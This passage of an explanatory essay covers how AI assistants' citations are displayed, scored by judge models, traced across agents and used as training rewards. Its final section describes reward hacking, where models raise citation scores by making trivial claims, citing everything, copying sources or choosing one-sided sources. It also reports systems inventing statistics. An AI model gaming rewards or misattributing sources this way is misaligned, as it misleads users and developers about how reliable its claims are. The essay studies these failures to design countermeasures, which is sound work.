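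This is limited evidence for sidebars, partly because a language model scored the essays. Participants had to cite at least four sources and cited between five and six on average in every layout, so the experiment can't show much about whether people would use sources by choice. It also contained no planted errors, and a better essay doesn't show that its writer caught more mistakes. The evidence here does not yet show that any layout helps users do so.

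Support is stronger for keeping the evidence in the same window. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could unfold two documents on the same screen. They rated this evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the system was right, but used it less often when there was also a written explanation. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each one was. An assistant should therefore show the source's name with each quotation.

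Colour can direct people to weak evidence. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) underlined each quotation in an AI answer in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely it matched the source document. The 26 participants, who write or produce stories about climate change, moved their cursors over citations six times as often with the colours as without them, but much of that increase came from having the coloured quotations as something new to point at. Almost 95% of the movements were over underlines, and participants pointed at the numbered citations less often than before.

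The colours changed where people looked. Participants who used both kinds of marker made about 3.2 cursor movements for each yellow or red quotation, compared with 0.9 for each green one. The warnings were also accurate, since 79 of the 84 flagged quotations were wrong. But the researchers didn't check the green quotations, so the number of missed errors is unknown. Participants' trust rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7. That increase may be unwise, because a quotation can match its source exactly and still not support the claim.

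Most of the flagged quotations were invented or attributed to the wrong document. Software that can detect such errors should make the assistant fix them before the user sees the answer. It is better to use colours only to mark doubts that a person has to resolve.

### Which claims to check first

A better display makes each check more valuable as well as quicker. The earlier rule, to check a claim when its expected loss (*p* × *L*) exceeds the cost of checking (*C*), assumes that a check always finds the error. If people catch only a share *d* of errors, a check is worth

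*d* × *p* × *L* − *C*.

If a claim has an expected loss of £2 and a user's time is worth 50p a minute, the error rates and times from Irons and colleagues imply that a check is worth about 60p with an explanation, £1.09 with the full document and £1.34 with three passages. Checking with passages takes a few seconds longer than with an explanation but is worth more than twice as much. These figures leave out correct claims that people wrongly reject, which are more common with passages. If rejecting one only means a second look at the document, checking with passages is still worth considerably more.

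The assistant should also suggest which few claims to check, for example those it is least sure of. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They then sent the 280 least certain sentences (15%) to human raters, whose majority verdict was right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the fact-checker on the same sentences.

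Using human verdicts for the sentences where the AI fact-checker was unsure, and its own verdicts for the rest, raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the evidence the fact-checker had found. Human raters working alone on all the sentences reached only 80.6%, so their effort was useful where the fact-checker was unsure and mostly wasted elsewhere. The gain might be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the cut-off for sending sentences to raters that worked best on this same set.

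Some doubtful claims don't matter, so the order should depend on both how doubtful a claim is and how much an error in it would matter. The table uses invented figures to rank five claims from a report on LED street lamps by expected loss.

| Claim | Chance wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamps last about 20 years | 20% | £400,000 | £80,000 |
| The town's bill will fall by about 60% | 40% | £150,000 | £60,000 |
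| The loan scheme is still open | 30% | £100,000 | £30,000 |
| The lamps need cleaning every few years | 50% | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| The neighbouring town replaced 4,000 lamps | 2% | £5,000 | £100 |

The assistant should put forward the first three claims. The claim about cleaning ranks fourth, even though it is the most doubtful. The assistant will rarely know the loss in pounds, but it can usually judge whether a different answer would change the user's decision. It should also favour a figure that other claims depend on, because one check then covers several claims. None of these experiments tested such a list, so the best length is a guess, but three to five claims seems reasonable given how few sources people open.

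### Three formats

When an assistant gives a short answer, it should quote the key sentence from the source directly below, visible without a click, with the source's name and a link to the passage. Any further explanation should come after the quotation, since Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations to draw attention to the sources. For a question about a tax appeal deadline, the assistant would give the deadline, quote the sentence from the tax authority's page that sets it, and then explain how to appeal.

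A company that designs answers to please users will tend to add explanations, even if users then miss more errors. When the answer was right, people in that experiment rated its justification at 6.0 out of 7 with links and an explanation, but 4.5 with links alone. With the explanation, they were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question (13%, against 34%).

A long report should open with the few claims to check first, each with its source passage and a brief note on what depends on it. The body usually has enough citations to justify a sidebar that shows the quotation beside each one. On a phone, which has no room for a sidebar and no cursor for hovering, the quotation can unfold below the sentence. The main conclusions need both supporting and contradicting excerpts, as in the prototype by Kambhamettu and colleagues. A conclusion that draws on a whole document should also link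 to the full text.

**A data table** needs evidence for each cell. A cell with a single fact, such as a price or a place, can open the passage it came from. A cell with a list or summary should open the full document with the relevant passages highlighted, and a cell with a calculated figure should open the inputs and the formula. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this, from a test of citations on a chatbot's claims about data. People judged incorrect claims to be less accurate when the claims came with citations than when they came with the program code or nothing. They judged correct claims to be more accurate with citations than with nothing.

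Checking every cell is rarely practical. At 33 seconds each, a table with 200 cells would take 110 minutes. If the assistant highlights the 30 cells that most need checking, checking only those takes about 17 minutes. An organisation that checks many tables can also plant a few wrong cells, count how many its staff catch, and correct them afterwards. This would give the organisation its own value of *d*, which it could not learn from its staff's confidence or speed.

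## Measuring whether citations hold up

A developer also has to know how many errors an assistant makes, which means checking thousands of citations. The graduate students who worked for Hirsch and colleagues took ten minutes per sentence, and at that pace one person would need roughly a year to check 10,000 sentences. Most researchers therefore use a judge model to check citations, so a published score depends on the judge and the scoring rules as well as on the assistant.

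### The scoring procedure

Most scoring methods follow the same steps:

1. Split the report into claims.
2. Decide which claims need support.
3. Pair each claim with its citations.
4. Fetch the cited sources.
5. Judge whether each source supports its claim.
6. Add up the verdicts.

The usual measures come from the 2023 study of AI search engines by Liu and colleagues. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing support that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. An assistant that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision, so neither measure is enough alone.

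Take a report with 10 claims that need support, of which its citations fully support six. It has 12 citations, and nine of them support their claims. Then

recall = 6 / 10 = 60%

precision = 9 / 12 = 75%.

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 67%.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A report with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average of the two is 55%.

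Liu and colleagues had 34 people judge answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, collected in February and March 2023. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. These averages are now mainly of historical interest, but the answers that people rated as more useful also tended to have less precise citations (a correlation of −0.96), which still matters for anyone designing a score. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because some engines copied heavily from the pages they cited. Copying raises precision because the cited page nearly always supports text taken from it, but the copied text often didn't help answer the question.

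### Choices that change the score

Scorers have to decide which claims need support. Liu and colleagues included every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They excluded only things like questions to the user and the assistant's remarks about itself. A scorer who also excludes common knowledge will usually report higher recall for the same answer.

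Scores also depend on how much text counts as one claim. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one claim. If a sentence gives the number of street lamps a town replaced, the year and the cost, and only the year is wrong, the whole sentence fails. A scorer who splits it into three claims would count two successes. Software doesn't always split text as finely as people do. In tests for the benchmark *DEER*, the model chosen to split text into claims found 5.2 per paragraph, while human experts found 7.2. It still covered 91% of the experts' claims, presumably because it merged some of them.

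#### Citations in another sentence

Writers seldom repeat a citation after every sentence, so a claim without one may still have a source. *DEER* looks for it by *back-tracking*. A model identifies the earlier sentences that a claim depends on, and the claim inherits their citations. If *C*(*s*) is the set of citations on sentence *s*, and *s* depends on earlier sentences *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the sources to check are

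*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ *C*(*r*₁) ∪ *C*(*r*₂) ∪ …

The table paraphrases an example from the paper.

| Sentence | Its own citation | Source to check |
|---|---|---|
| Layered solar cells have passed 45% efficiency in laboratories. | Source 1 | Source 1 |
| The gain comes from layering different semiconductors. | None | Source 1, from the previous sentence |
| Solar farms will need less land as a result. | None | Source 1, from the previous paragraph |
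| The new panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. | None | None |

The judge still has to confirm that source 1 supports the second and third sentences, so a wrongly inherited citation doesn't automatically earn credit. The hurricane claim has no source, but a recall score has to count it as unsupported, or an assistant could raise its score by leaving citations out.

Back-tracking is fair to the writer, but it can overstate how easily users can verify claims, because a user may not guess that a citation in the previous paragraph covers the sentence about land. Reporting recall twice, once with only the citations on each sentence and once with the inherited ones included, would be more informative.

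#### Partial support

A citation may support only part of a claim. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count towards precision. A partly supporting citation counts as a failure if the sources together leave part of the sentence unsupported, or if another source supports the whole sentence alone.

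The rule for counting partial support can more than double a citation precision score. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had a judge model assess 4,649 real references that three AI models gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. The judge found that 37.4% of the references fully supported their claims, 46.7% partly supported them and 15.9% didn't support them at all. Precision is therefore 37% if partial support counts as failure and 84% if it counts as success. A published score means little unless the authors say which rule they used, and publishing all three shares is better.

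#### Existence and support

The easiest thing to check about a reference is whether it exists, but a real reference may not support the claim it's attached to. Jeong found that about 35 (0.7%) of the 4,863 references that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 produced were invented, while roughly one in six of the real ones didn't support its claim. In one answer, a model wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic Covid-19 had stayed at about 91%, which is roughly right, and named the correct trial, but the reference number it gave belongs to an eye-medicine paper that doesn't mention vaccines.

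The 15.9% is uncertain. A judge from a different company, Claude Opus 4.7, gave 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, but rechecking 149 references using the full text gave 16.1%, so missing text doesn't seem to explain the result. People without medical expertise flagged fewer references than the judge did and agreed with it only modestly. Jeong has not yet compared the judge with medical experts.

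Mistakes in the scoring software nearly distorted both results. Jeong's first count of invented references was more than ten times too high because the software counted papers as nonexistent when an overloaded database temporarily failed. Another bug cut about 11% of the claims down to fragments of a reference, which the judge marked as unsupported because they contained no claim to assess.

References can also be real but unrelated to the subject. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the valid references from one research agent, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. The paper presents a rival system, which came out best in the same comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

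#### Pages that will not load

If the software fails to fetch a cited page, the judge can't assess it, and the scorer can count the claim as a failure, leave it out or put it in a separate category. *Deep FinResearch Bench*, in which researchers at JPMorgan Chase tested AI-written investment reports, uses a separate category for links that were inaccessible or too general, or that led to pages that keep changing. The last column below leaves out the claims in that category.

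| Agent (model) | Supported | Not in the cited source | Could not be checked | Supported, among claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 88% |
| Perplexity (Sonar Reasoning) | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 80% |
| Gemini (2.5 Pro) | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 80% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 61% |

Perplexity leads Gemini by six points if claims that can't be checked count as failures, and the two are level if the scorer excludes those claims. A page that won't open is a failure for the user, but the difference matters to developers because fixing links is a separate job from fixing claims.

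### Working links, unsupported facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues) ran this kind of test on 14 models in May 2026. Each model searched the web and wrote cited reports. Software tested whether each link worked, and a judge model decided whether the page matched the claim's topic and whether it supported the facts. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
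|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 frontier models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. A user who glances at a linked page would see a working site on the right subject and would probably be reassured, even when the fact isn't there.

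The researchers also varied how many tool calls (searches or page requests) two of the models could make, from 2 to 150.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, an average of 42. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which source said what when they have to combine more material.

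#### How much of this is the method?

These metrics measure whether the cited pages support the claims, though the paper calls this factual accuracy. A citation passes only if the judge finds the facts supported by or consistent with the page, so a claim the judge is unsure about counts as a failure. A cautious judge will therefore give low scores even to good reports.

The rule for pairing claims with citations also lowers the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. For example, a paragraph might say that many towns are replacing their lamps, that residents often prefer warmer light, and that a neighbouring town paid £1.2 million, with one citation at the end for the cost. If the cited report gives only the cost, this rule produces one success and two failures, or 33%. Under the definitions of Liu and colleagues,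 the same paragraph has a precision of 100%, because its one citation supports the cost, and a recall of 33%, because the other two claims have no citation.

This could also explain part of the fall. If models that search more also write longer passages between citations, the rule would produce more failures even if the citations were no worse.

The starting points may also be unreliable, because a model can't cite much with two tool calls. GPT-5.4's 78.6%, for example, is what 11 successes out of 14 would give. The average fall is 23 points when measured from ten tool calls instead of two. The main comparison may also use fewer than the 130 questions the paper reports. Every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 questions per model.

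The authors work at PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on technology and may benefit if clients worry about AI reports. They adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, which is a small sample for comparing 14 models. Jeong found the same pattern with a different method, so it still seems likely that cited sources support the claims much less often than the links work. The exact percentages, especially the 42-point fall, need to be replicated with another judge and another pairing rule.

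### Audits of research products

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested products as people use them, by running 303 questions through their websites. It compares every statement in an answer with every source the answer lists, whether or not the statement cites that source. This produces two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it.

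In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its *citation accuracy* (the same idea as precision) is 4/7, or 57%. The grid of support has ten marks, each an opportunity to cite a supporting source. The answer used four of them, so its *citation thoroughness* is 40%. The grids also show whether an unsupported citation is easy to fix. If another listed source supports the statement, the assistant only has to change the link; otherwise, it has to find new evidence or drop the claim.

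The table shows results from August 2025 for the products' deep research modes, including Copilot's "Think Deeper".

| Product | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% |

Some of these figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations, of which three or four would be accurate. Yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. This is possible only if nearly all the accurate citations belong to statements that the judge marked irrelevant. The paper's text also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than in the table. The judge was GPT-5, the model behind the best-scoring product. Judge models are known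 to be biased towards their own output, though this may matter less when they compare a statement with a source than when they rate style.

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (September 2026) scored newer research agents on citation quality. Claude's agent running Opus 5 scored 67.3, LongCat's own agent 65.0, ChatGPT's running GPT-5.6 Sol 64.4, and Gemini's running Gemini 3.7 Flash 32.7. LongCat's developer published these scores but did not rank its own agent first. Gemini's low score fits the smoothing tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, in which its research agent also did worst.

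*CompareDR*, from November 2026, tests nine systems, including ChatGPT Deep Research running GPT-6. Its automatic evaluator chose the same report as people, or agreed on a tie, for 69 of 80 pairs. But evidence makes up only 30% of a report's total score. A report that scores 90 on everything else and 50 on evidence would still get 78 overall, so anyone interested in citations has to look at the evidence score separately.

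Scores from different audits aren't directly comparable. The same agent can score 80% in one audit and 50% in another because the questions, the pairing rule or the judge changed. Comparisons within a single audit are safer, since the same rules apply to every system.

### How far to trust a judge model

Published agreement between judge models and people ranges from moderate to very good:

- For *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an audit of AI models with web search, three people labelled 200 samples for each of five tasks. The small model GPT-4o mini agreed well with their majority verdicts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.88).
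- *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two annotators. They agreed on 80% to 95% of claims, depending on the judge and the annotator.
- For *DeepTRACE*, the correlation between GPT-5 and people on 100 judgements of support was 0.62.

People disagree with each other too, which limits how high these numbers can go. In the multimodal audit, the two annotators agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. It isn't obvious that the annotator was right.

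High agreement also doesn't guarantee that a judge notices the errors that matter. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites recent findings that citation judges accept claims that the cited passages don't justify, and that changing the definition of an error changes which judge ranks highest.

#### Cheap and expensive judges

In July 2026, another PwC group with several of the same authors tested whether a better judge has to be more expensive (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*). They built a long report on 25 topics and deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date, reversing cause and effect or linking to the wrong page. One edited claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as infinite. Eight judges assessed 624 pairs of claims and citations.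 The F1 scores below measure how well each judge identified the citations that deserved to pass.

| Judge | Relative cost | F1 for relevance | F1 for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
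| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

A judge's cost was a poor guide to its quality. The differences between judges on support were small enough to be due to chance, and the best judge on relevance was one of the cheapest.

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini had similar F1 scores as citation judges, but their error rates were very different. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the citations that supported their claims, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18%. The published scores imply that GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted about 2% of the bad citations and GPT-5.4-mini about 14%. If those rates held for a report in which 80% of the citations were sound, GPT-OSS-120B would accept about 43% of the citations and GPT-5.4-mini about 68%. That difference of about 25 percentage points is as large as many of the differences between assistants in published audits.

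All the judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the planted errors, depending on the type of edit. Their main problem was rejecting sound citations. The new test used the same scoring pipeline as *Cited but Not Verified*, so the low scores in that paper may partly reflect a strict judge.

The test has limits. It uses one artificial report, and real errors may be subtler than planted ones. Six models proposed the correct labels before a person reviewed them, and two of the six were also among the judges tested. On the 115 support decisions where the six disagreed, each matched the person's final label only 43% to 67% of the time. The labels may also be strict, because the researchers left about 40% of the claims unedited but only 18.4% of the citations passed on support, so many of the unedited claims must have failed too.

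#### Correcting for a judge's errors

A developer who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the total. Let *t* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the share of supported claims that the judge passes, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly passes. The judge will report

*m* = *a* × *t* + *b* × (1 − *t*),

which rearranges to

*t* = (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

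Suppose a judge passes 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. If 50 of 100 claims are supported, it passes 45 of those and 15 of the other 50, so the measured support rate is 60%. The correction gives (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5, which is the true support rate.

A judge like this is quite realistic. Its verdicts would have a 0.61 correlation with the truth, almost the same as the 0.62 correlation between *DeepTRACE*'s judge and people.

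The same judge also makes assistants look more alike than they are. If another assistant's true score is 70%, the judge gives it 72%, so a real difference of 20 points shrinks to 12. The ranking stays correct as long as the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both assistants, but it may be wrong if one assistant's writing style makes the judge more likely to accept its citations.

To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to label a sample of the claims, and a small sample makes the correction imprecise. With 100 unsupported claims in the sample, an observed *b* of 30% could reflect a true rate from 21% to 39%. The corrected score would then lie between about 41% and 57%, even if *a* is exactly right. The sample also has to come from the reports under test, because a judge that is accurate on encyclopedia articles may be much less accurate on financial tables.

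A judge's mistakes sometimes largely cancel out in the total. In a check for *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has language models write an encyclopedia, a human expert reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts. The judge had labelled 33 claims supported, 33 refuted and 33 lacking enough evidence, while the expert's totals were 37, 24 and 38. Their totals for supported claims were close, even though they disagreed about individual claims. In the worked example, however, the judge wrongly accepts 15 claims and wrongly rejects five, so its total for supported claims is ten too high. Even when the total is correct, a user can't tell from it whether a particular citation is sound.

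### Tracing errors between agents

A score for the finished report doesn't tell the developer what to fix. In a system where several agents pass notes to each other, any of them could have introduced the fault. The tracing method of Hirsch and colleagues, from August 2026, tests each agent only against the material it received. For every faulty sentence in the report, it starts with the agent that wrote the final version and asks:

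1. Does the agent's input fully support the sentence? If not, the agent made something up.
2. Is the support still complete without the parts of the input that had no citation? If not, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the agent left it out.
4. Do the inputs that share the sentence's citations support it by themselves? If not, some citations are missing.

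If the sentence passes every test, the method moves to the agent that wrote the supporting input and starts again. It stops when it finds a fault or reaches an original document. The method uses the system's own log of retrieved pages, so it doesn't have to fetch them again and can detect a web address that the system never visited.

The table shows the results for three open-source systems on 20 research questions. The orchestrator is the agent that assembles the final report.

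| System | Citation recall | Faults traced to the orchestrator | Faults that were invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit have different citation problems that need different repairs, which recall alone doesn't show. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the identification numbers of another agent's notes instead of the sources, an error that software could correct. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them. It ran on a much smaller model than the other systems' orchestrators, and Hirsch and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for the invented statistics, though they didn't test it by changing the model.

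The method tends to attribute faults to the last agent in the chain because it stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the fault to the orchestrator. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences and its orchestrator in only 31%, yet the method attributed 84.7% of the faults in the final reports to the orchestrator. A perfect orchestrator would therefore remove less than 84.7% of the faults, since some would remain and be attributed to the researcher instead.

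Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator short excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| With original excerpts | 69.7% | 94.1% |
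| With the extra instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The overall quality of the reports barely changed. Recall improved by five points, but its standard errors are three to four points, so the improvement might partly be chance. After the extra instruction, the orchestrator's share of the faults fell from 84.7% to 77.0% and the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The developer can use this breakdown to decide where to look next.

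### What citation scores leave out

Recall and precision don't show whether a report omits important evidence. *DeepTRACE* measures omission in a limited way, by recording whether answers to 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, contain at least one statement on each side. This is an easy test to pass, but GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 55% of these questions and Copilot's Think Deeper to 95%. Measuring omission more fully requires a separate search for evidence, because the missing sources aren't in the report.

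The scores also don't account for a source's reliability, so an assistant gets full marks for accurately repeating Thomas Germain's post about his invented championship. *DEER* measures the reliability and diversity of a report's references separately from whether they support its claims. This separation is sensible because a developer can't tell from one blended score whether the assistant misread good sources or accurately repeated bad ones.

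If developers measure only whether a source supports a claim, a citation to a whole 200-page evaluation counts the same as a link that opens at the right paragraph, although the first takes users far longer to check. Developers can estimate part of the checking effort automatically, for example by counting the words between the point where a link opens and the end of the supporting passage. They still need experiments with people to learn whether users notice bad citations.

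## Training assistants to make checkable claims

A developer who can score an assistant's answers can also use the scores to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a person or program gives each one a score (the *reward*), and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the developer intended.

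### People's preferences

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a simple text browser. The model could copy extracts from the pages it visited to use as references. Contractors then compared pairs of answers to the same question, along with their extracts. They had to choose the better answer overall, and could also rate the references and mark how well each claim was supported. They didn't have to check the facts independently, because the researchers thought that would be too difficult and subjective.

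Comparing two answers took a rater about ten minutes, so the 21,500 comparisons in the dataset represent roughly 3,600 hours of work. Training used only the rater's final choice. A *reward model* learned to predict that choice. For each question, the best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. Raters preferred its answers to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time.

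Nakano and colleagues warn that this procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also point out that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could increase overreliance.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that makes evidence quicker to judge by backing each answer with an exact quotation from one document. Raters saw the claim and the quotation in separate boxes. They decided whether the claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole claim was true, then chose the better of two answers. The reward model received the same quotation as the raters, without the rest of the document.

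Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. The researchers then had the system reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model scored its answer below a threshold. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the figures rose to about 90% and 80% of the questions it still answered. The table applies these results to 100 questions of each type.

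| Questions | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual, answering all | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Short factual, declining 30% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Explanation, answering all | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Explanation, declining 30% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

For the factual questions, declining removed 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good. For the explanations, declining removed 19 bad answers and 11 good ones, so a ratio of about 0.6 is enough.

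Rewarding GopherCite for supported answers did not make it truthful. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues note that answering with a quote encourages such answers, because there may be no page saying that Red Bull doesn't give people wings.

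### Automatic scores

Later projects mostly replaced the raters with software. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained the small model LLaMA-2-7B with three rewards, for citation recall, citation precision and correctness (how many key facts from a supplied list the answer includes). Each key fact, sentence or citation that passes earns 0.2 points, and each that fails loses 0.2. A small language model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checks whether the citations support the sentence. Each reward is applied at the sentence or citation that earned it, so the training signal identifies which part of the answer was at fault. On one set of long-answer questions, this produced a citation precision of 60%, compared with 51% when the model received a single total for the whole answer.

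The researchers also tested leaving out some of the rewards. The table shows the results for ambiguous questions, with one column for questions whose answer is a list.

| Rewards used | Key facts included | Citation recall | Citation precision | Key facts included (list questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2% | 77.7% | 75.0% | 17.5% |
| Correctness only | 41.3% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 23.1% |
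| Citations only | 39.8% | 79.4% | 75.7% | 12.6% |

When trained with only the correctness reward, the model wrote longer answers and its citations got much worse. Training with only the citation rewards improved its citations slightly, but the model left out more than a quarter of the listed items it would otherwise have included.

The gains in citation quality are probably somewhat overstated, because the benchmark measures support with the same kind of automatic check that supplied the rewards. The model also did better on a separate set of expert questions, where the share of supported sentences rose from 51% to 66%. But its answers there were no more accurate, with the share of factual claims staying at about 84%, and their average length fell from 3.4 sentences to 2.9.

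#### Rewards for long reports

A list of key facts is hard to write for an open-ended question. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, have a language model write the marking criteria instead, and revise them during training. The steps are:

1. A model searches the web for the question and writes some initial criteria based on what it finds.
2. The agent in training researches the question several times and writes several answers.
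3. The criteria-writing model compares the answers and adds criteria for strengths worth rewarding and faults worth penalising.
4. A judge model scores each answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The system drops criteria that every answer meets equally well, since they can't show which answer is better.

The main reward is the weighted sum of an answer's scores on each criterion, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose two criteria each have a weight of 1, and a third, for copying the source word for word, has a weight of −1. An answer that meets the first two by copying scores (1 + 1 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, while one that meets them in its own words scores 1. A separate reward encourages citations that support the claims they accompany.

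The resulting agent, DR Tulu, has only eight billion parameters. During this stage of training, its average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. On the benchmark that includes citation recall and precision, DR Tulu's score rose from 72.3 to 88.3. These scores combine several qualities, so they don't show how much the citation reward contributed.

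They also don't show that DR Tulu's conclusions are sound. In the smoothing tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, more than half of its main conclusions needed an important change. An agent can apparently learn to cite individual sentences well and still overstate what its sources show together.

### How models exploit citation rewards

The easiest way to raise a citation score is to say very little. Suppose one report on LED street lamps has ten sentences, and its citations support seven of them. Another has five obvious sentences, such as "Street lamps use electricity", all supported. The experiment by Huang and colleagues scored recall by adding 0.2 points for each supported sentence and subtracting 0.2 for each unsupported one. Under that rule, the first report scores (7 − 3) × 0.2 = 0.8 and the second scores 5 × 0.2 = 1.0.

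Now suppose the question has six key facts. The first report includes five and earns (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.8 for correctness. The second includes one and earns (1 − 5) × 0.2 = −0.8. The totals are 1.6 and 0.2, so the useful report scores higher.

Other shortcuts need other countermeasures.

| Shortcut | Why it raises the reward | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Making a few obvious claims | They are easy to support | Also reward the important facts included |
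| Citing everything | Some of the text will probably support the claim | Reward precision and limit how much the model can cite |
| Copying the source | Its own words nearly always match it | Penalise copying |
| Choosing one-sided sources | Each source still supports its claim | Have another model search for opposing evidence |
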